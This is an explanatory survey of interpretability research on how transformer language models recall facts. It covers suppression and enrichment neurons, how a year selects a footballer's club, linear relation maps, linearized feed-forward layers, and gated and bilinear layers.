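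In five versions of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model it examined. Some newer models are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times. In most of the looped models that *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined, prediction and suppression neurons were mainly in the closing layers, which run only once.

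These counts show that late layers can make sets of tokens less likely, but not that they do this to a fact's rivals. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* suggests several possible purposes for this suppression, including removing features that the model no longer needs, ruling out invalid tokens and adjusting confidence. In some Pythia models, predictions became less certain in the final layers, which fits adjusting confidence better than a growing lead for the right answer.

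Models can also suppress the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. The correct count was present in the residual stream, but a few late components, mostly in the last two layers, promoted a wrong one.

### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they read

Suppression neurons are defined by their output vectors alone. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, instead compared what a neuron writes with what it reads. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors:

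cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in·w_out) / (|w_in|·|w_out|)

The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its sign determines whether a gated neuron strengthens or weakens the direction it reads. Suppose the stream's dot product with w_in is r, and the gate's reading is g. Ignoring normalization, the neuron changes r to

r·(1 + Swish(g)·(w_in·w_out))

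With a gate reading of 2, r grows by 53 percent if the dot product of the two vectors is 0.3 and shrinks by 53 percent if it is −0.3. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons that increase r enrichment neurons if the cosine between the vectors is above 0.5, and neurons that decrease r depletion neurons if it is below −0.5.

The median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end in all 12 models tested, which came from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. More than 80 percent of these were enrichment neurons whose gate reads a separate direction, which determines when the neuron is active.

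Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons build up a subject's attributes and the late ones remove attributes the model does not need for the next word. This would match the order in Yan and Jia's lists, where the model first raises all answers and then lowers some. But Gerstner and Schütze have not yet tested the idea by removing neurons, and the cosine is weak evidence about any single fact.

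One reason is that similar vectors can stand for different concepts. If the directions for Ireland and Dublin are similar, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" has a high cosine, so it counts as strengthening its input even though it has looked up a capital. The France neuron from the section on lookup also looks up a capital, but its cosine is zero if the Paris direction is at right angles to those for France and capital, so it would not count as an enrichment neuron.

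The effect of a gated neuron can also reverse. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so with a gate reading of −1, the enrichment neuron in the example above weakens its direction by 8 percent. Gerstner and Schütze found such a reversal in OLMo-7B, where a depletion neuron in the last layer usually weakens "again" but strengthens it in some contexts where "again" is a plausible next word. A tool they later released (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) therefore shows text examples for all four combinations of positive and negative readings.

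Even if most late neurons weaken what they read, the cosine doesn't reveal whether that is Tokyo, France or a feature of grammar.

### Choosing by date

Prompts about a footballer's club show how conditional choice differs from the other kinds of selection. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" have the same subject and relation, but the year determines whether the answer is Real Madrid or Juventus. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) uses such pairs to trace how the year affects the answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It includes only pairs for which the model answered correctly for both years.

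They first blocked attention to the year from different positions, nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it from the subject's tokens reduced the probability of the right club most in the early to middle layers, while blocking it from the last position had an effect only from the middle layers on. The year therefore reaches the answer both through Ronaldo's vector, which takes in the year and passes the result on, and through the last position, which attends to the year directly.

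To examine the route through the subject, the team replaced the vector at the last token of Ronaldo's name in the 2020 prompt with the one from the 2010 prompt. The logit of Real Madrid rose and that of Juventus fell, while those of answers for other years hardly changed. The patch also removed the 2020 vector, which had supported Juventus, so the logit of Juventus could have fallen without anything suppressing it.

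One possible explanation is that "2010" adds the same vector to every subject, though that would not be enough for all dated facts. If another player had moved from Juventus to Real Madrid between the same years, the four answers would have the same structure as the births and deaths, and no sum of a player vector and a year vector could give all four correctly. To test this explanation, the researchers estimated the average shift between the two years from other subjects and added it to Ronaldo's 2020 vector. No position in the question could read the year, so the model had to rely on the vector.

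| Model | Lead recovered with the true vector | Lead recovered with the average shift | Answers changed by removing relation-sensitive readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 8% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 8% | 52% |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24% | −1% | 67% |

The average shift had at most about a quarter of the true vector's effect. Most of the change in Ronaldo's vector is therefore specific to Ronaldo, so it depends on subject and year together.

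The last column of the table covers the next step, in which attention heads carry information from the subject to the last position. Niwa and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the subject changed when the relation changed, for example from "played for" to "was attending". They selected the most sensitive tenth and removed only what these heads carried from the subject's last token. On held-out questions, this changed 52 to 67 percent of the answers. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed 8 to 12 percent, and removing those from heads sensitive to the year changed 2 to 5 percent.

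These heads resemble the construction with one head per relation, in which the relation determines which heads read the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such heads in Pythia-2.8B. The newer models may rely on them more, but the studies also used different prompts and different methods to identify the heads.

On the direct route, the information that attention delivers about the year barely favours either club until feed-forward layers, mainly in the upper part of the network, have processed it. The team measured what attention carried from the year to the last position in both prompts and added the difference to the 2020 run at every layer. This restored between 37 and about 49 percent of Real Madrid's lead over Juventus in the 2010 run when the feed-forward layers at the last position could respond, but at most 1 percent when the team held those layers' outputs at their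 original 2020 values.

This is the strongest evidence that feed-forward layers help choose between rival answers, but it doesn't show how. The layers could look up a club from the player and the year, or strengthen a club that is already in the stream. The researchers also tested for an average shift only on the route through the subject, so part of the direct route's effect could be a general preference for certain clubs in certain years.

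The effects of the two routes add up, although each route involves more than addition. When the researchers left only one route open at a time, the two gains in the right answer's lead summed to within 5 percent of the gain with both open in three models, and to 7 percent below it in the fourth. Weakening the route through the subject did not strengthen the direct one. With both open, 69 to 90 percent of the year's normal effect remained. Each route on its own favoured the right answer in 73 to 82 percent of the questions where at least one of them did. Under stricter criteria, this share fell to between 42 and 66 percent.

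The balance between the routes depends on the relation. For political offices and other positions, 64 to 75 percent of the combined gain came through the subject, compared with 20 to 46 percent for sports teams. Facts that relied more on one route in one model tended to do so in the others, so the difference probably comes from the facts rather than from accidents of training.

All the prompts were in English and put the year before the subject, which the route through the subject requires. "The capital of France is" also puts the relation before the subject, so France's vector could already favour Paris. In "France's capital is", the relation comes after the subject, so the model would have to select the answer at a later position.

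## How much nonlinearity does selection need?

"Nonlinearity" refers to two operations in a feed-forward layer. An activation function transforms each number separately. GELU, for example, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. A gate determines which linear map the layer applies to its input.

In a ReLU layer, a neuron's pre-activation determines both whether the neuron is active and how large its output is. The layer is a linear map for any fixed set of active neurons, and the map changes when an input activates a different set. SwiGLU separates the two operations more clearly, because each neuron's gate reads the residual stream with its own weights.

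The births and deaths that no sum can get right need only a gate. Let p be 1 for person A and −1 for person B, and let a positive result mean Paris and a negative one London:

| Relation | Linear map | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 1·p | 1 (Paris) | −1 (London) |
| died | −1·p | −1 (London) | 1 (Paris) |

Each row is linear in p. The difficulty is only in changing the multiplier from 1 to −1 when the relation changes.

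### One linear map per relation

Trained models behave in a similar way for many relations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, kept the relation constant and asked how the model's final vector F depends on the subject's vector s from an earlier layer. They approximated this dependence as

F(s) ≈ β·W·s + b

and estimated the parts as follows:

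1. For each of eight subjects, they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of s on each entry of F.
2. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(s) − W·s.
3. β is a single number for the whole model, 2.25 for GPT-J. It is necessary because W alone underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another.

They then applied the map to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same top token as the full model. For "The capital of … is", it did 84 percent of the time. They tested 47 relations, and for 48 percent of them the map matched the model on a majority of subjects. But for the CEOs of companies, no linear method agreed with GPT-J more than 6 percent of the time, even though the model named 69 of them correctly.

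The map also predicts the effect of interventions. Hernandez and colleagues inverted it to calculate the change in s that would make the model give a different answer, then applied that change. For capitals, the model gave the intended answer in 94 percent of cases.

The maps worked much worse on the subject's bare embedding, so earlier layers must first add information to the subject's vector. The approximation therefore covers reading out an attribute but not looking it up.

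Even the readout may be less linear than the 84 percent figure suggests. Between pairs of countries, the final vector changed on average 4.2 times as much as W predicted. For an exactly linear function, the ratio would be 1. Hernandez and colleagues give layer normalization as one reason W can get the size of a change wrong. A function that is flat near each country and steep in between would also produce this mismatch.

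An attribute can also be linearly readable without being the model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again. Over 11,891 prompts, the model gave the true answer only 2 percent of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54 percent of the time.

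These results suggest that some of the nonlinear computation builds the subject's vector. The rest may switch from the map for "capital" to the map for "currency", but these experiments could not show this because they fitted each relation separately.

### How much the maps differ

If each relation has its own matrix W, changing the relation requires a gate. But if two relations share a matrix and differ only in the constant b, changing the relation means adding a different vector, as in additive recall.

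Rohweder and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between maps. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and for which OLMo-3-7B gave both cities correctly. The complete map for capitals got 12 of the 22 right. Its constant combined with the matrix for largest cities still produced the capital for 12 countries. The same constant produced 6 capitals with a matrix from a prompt about currencies, and none on its own.

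So most of the separation between "capital" and "largest city" comes from the constant, but the matrices are not fully interchangeable. Addition can work here because none of these cities is the capital of one country and the largest city of another. Births and deaths would need different matrices because the same cities appear in both relations.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap by applying each relation's map to the subjects of the others. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were nearly interchangeable, and each was about 65 percent accurate on all three kinds of subject. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than a specific relation.

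They also compressed all 47 maps into one model. The matrices for GPT-J have 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues instead built each matrix as a weighted sum of shared ones:

W_r = r₁·M₁ + r₂·M₂ + …

The weights r₁, r₂ and so on are linear functions of a vector for the relation. With fewer than a million parameters, this model was more accurate than separate maps estimated from Jacobians, which averaged 41 percent. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation's vector did not help. The only nonlinear step is therefore multiplying the relation's weights by the subject's vector.

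However, part of the compressed model's success is memorization. Christ and colleagues trained it on the correct answers for the same facts they used in the comparison. For new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, it was 42 percent accurate, compared with 30 percent for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

The 48 percent figure for linear relations is also uncertain, and may be too low because Jacobians are a crude way to find a linear map. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear map directly to reproduce the model's probabilities and found linear relations that the older method had missed. How well this worked depended on the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Their questions, about properties of a sentence such as its tense, were also easier than naming a capital.

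The method can also make relations look too linear, because it checks only the first token of an answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied, which a map can match without encoding any particular university. For two relations whose answers are years, agreement was at first 100 percent because the map and the model both predicted a space. After a correction, agreement fell to 74 and 79 percent.

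Whether a relation is linear seems to depend largely on the subject's vector. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues' readout with the neutral phrase "is known for" predicted how well the linear map would work (rank correlation 0.74).

### Replacing feed-forward layers with linear maps

Another approach is to remove the nonlinearity from a trained model and test the effect. Balogh (2026) did this in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, using six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each feed-forward layer, Balogh fitted the linear map that best reproduced the layer's output on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then replaced the layer with that map.

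The damage was often small. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 layers raised perplexity by at most 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase from replacing one layer was 1.9 percent, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513 percent.

Balogh then trained a simple gate that selects either the linear map or the original layer at each position. Applied to one layer at a time in GPT-2 models, the gate could send 25 to 56 percent of positions through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 percent. Perplexity generally rose more in the Pythia models.

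This works because the nonlinearity makes little difference at most positions. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the linear map raised the loss by a median of 0.003 nats, but by at least 0.45 nats at the worst 5 percent of positions.

Whether a position needs the nonlinearity depends on the context, not just on the word. Balogh listed 221 tokens that needed the nonlinearity on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also occurred often enough in other articles, only 47 still needed it, and 40 did better with the linear map. The correlation between the two sets of articles was 0.04.

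Gates given only part of the input provided weaker evidence for the role of context. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, a gate given only what earlier layers had added to the word's embedding scored 0.605 in the last layer. A gate given only the embedding scored 0.567. Neither predicts individual cases well.

### Why average perplexity says little about recall

Perplexity can rise only slightly even when a model loses much of its factual knowledge. Suppose that one token in 250 is the answer to a factual question, and that removing a nonlinearity lowers the probability the model gives these answers from 90 to 12 percent. This adds about 2 nats to the loss on each answer. If nothing else changes, the average loss rises by 0.008 nats and perplexity by 0.8 percent. That increase would stay below Balogh's threshold of 1 percent, even though the model has lost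 most of its recall.

In Pythia-2.8B, the fourth layer is the only one in which Balogh's gated version had lower perplexity than the original, by 0.13 percent. But it is also one of the five feed-forward layers that Google DeepMind's team found to look up athletes' sports. The gate may have kept the nonlinearity for athletes' names, or removed it with little effect on average perplexity. We can't tell which from perplexity, and Balogh did not test recall separately.

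Replacing one layer at a time also leaves all the others to do nonlinear work. Balogh permanently replaced several layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear ones and fine-tuned the rest. Replacing five of the 24 layers did not raise perplexity, but replacing twelve raised it by 72 percent.

In a longer run, a model with four linear layers had 13.5 percent lower perplexity than the original. Balogh interprets such gains as evidence that the nonlinearity in these layers was harmful. But ordinary fine-tuning without linear layers lowered perplexity by 14.8 percent, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training. A version with a learned mixture of linear and nonlinear processing did best, lowering perplexity by 17.3 percent.

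### Keeping the gate and removing the activation function

Balogh's linear maps remove both kinds of nonlinearity at the positions where they apply. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, instead trained models from scratch with a gate but no activation function. The layer, called sgatlin, has a large pool of neurons and uses only a few of them for each token:

g = the 8 largest entries of W_key·W_query·x, with all others set to 0

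output = Σᵢ gᵢ·(w_inᵢ·x)·w_outᵢ

Sixteen such groups work in parallel, so at most 128 neurons contribute at any position. If the gate values g stay the same, the output is a linear function of x. The nonlinearity comes from choosing eight neurons in each group and multiplying each one's reading by its gate value.

Adding an activation function to the neurons' readings made the model worse. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without an activation function, 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. One possible reason is that ReLU sets a selected neuron's output to zero whenever its reading is negative, so fewer than eight neurons in a group contribute to the layer's output.

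Schug also compared sgatlin with GELU and SwiGLU layers and with two types of expert layer, using equal computation and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Sgatlin improved perplexity across several computing budgets. This is weaker evidence about activation functions than the direct comparison, because sgatlin also has many more parameters for the same computation. Training times on current chips may still differ when computation is equal.

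The separate gate makes a new kind of patching possible. Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and collected pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together, as in "The turtle was slow". The experiment ran the model on one noun but replaced the gate values with those from a prompt about another noun. This changed which linear map the layer applied, but not directly the vector it applied the map to. Schug measured the effect as

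(lead after patching − original lead) / (lead in the other prompt − original lead)

where "lead" is the first noun's adjective's logit minus the second's. The result is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if the model behaves as if it had read the other noun.

The effects were moderate, and stronger at the noun than at the word "was". Patching the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but patching all four layers together had a much larger effect. So the choice of linear map carries part of the information about the fact. However, the prompts differed only in the noun, so the experiment tests how a fact is looked up from its subject and doesn't test how a gate would choose between two relations.

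### Selecting by multiplication

Bilinear layers remove even the choice of neurons. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers in which each neuron simply multiplies two linear readings of the stream:

activation = (w·x)·(v·x)

One such neuron is enough to answer all four questions about births and deaths. One reading, p, is 1 for person A and −1 for person B. The other, e, is 1 for "born" and −1 for "died". The output vector raises Paris and lowers London.

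| Question | p | e | p·e | Answer | (p + e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, born | 1 | 1 | 1 | Paris | 4 |
| A, died | 1 | −1 | −1 | London | 0 |
| B, born | −1 | 1 | −1 | London | 0 |
| B, died | −1 | −1 | 1 | Paris | 4 |

The ReLU solution needed two neurons, and neither reading here passes through an activation function. The last column also helps explain why the product works. The product equals ((p + e)² − (p − e)²)/4, and squaring 2 and −2 gives the same value, so the square groups A's birth with B's death.

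Pearce and colleagues use this fact to analyze bilinear layers from their weights alone. They write the layer's effect on any one output as a weighted sum of squares:

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

They describe the squares as behaving like XOR and found examples in trained models. In one model, a single square was enough to recognize images that resembled either a particular handwritten "1" or its photographic negative. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". This has the same structure as the births and deaths, because "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive.

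Language models seem to perform almost as well when their feed-forward layers are bilinear. Pearce and colleagues confirmed Shazeer's results. In their tests, bilinear layers reached the same loss for the same training time and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

A bilinear layer could also switch between linear maps. If the stream contains a subject s and a relation r, some neurons can multiply a reading of the relation by a reading of the subject. Their combined output is W_r·s, where W_r is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, as in the compressed model by Christ and colleagues. But that model was an external approximation of GPT-J, so it is not evidence that GPT-J's own layers multiply this way.

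Unlike a ReLU, multiplication has no threshold. If a question about Japan's capital leaves a trace of the France direction in the stream, the ReLU neuron for France and capital stays off, but a neuron that multiplies its France and capital readings adds a little of the Paris direction. One such error is harmless, but when many directions overlap, a layer without thresholds works only if the sum of these errors stays smaller than the right answer's lead.
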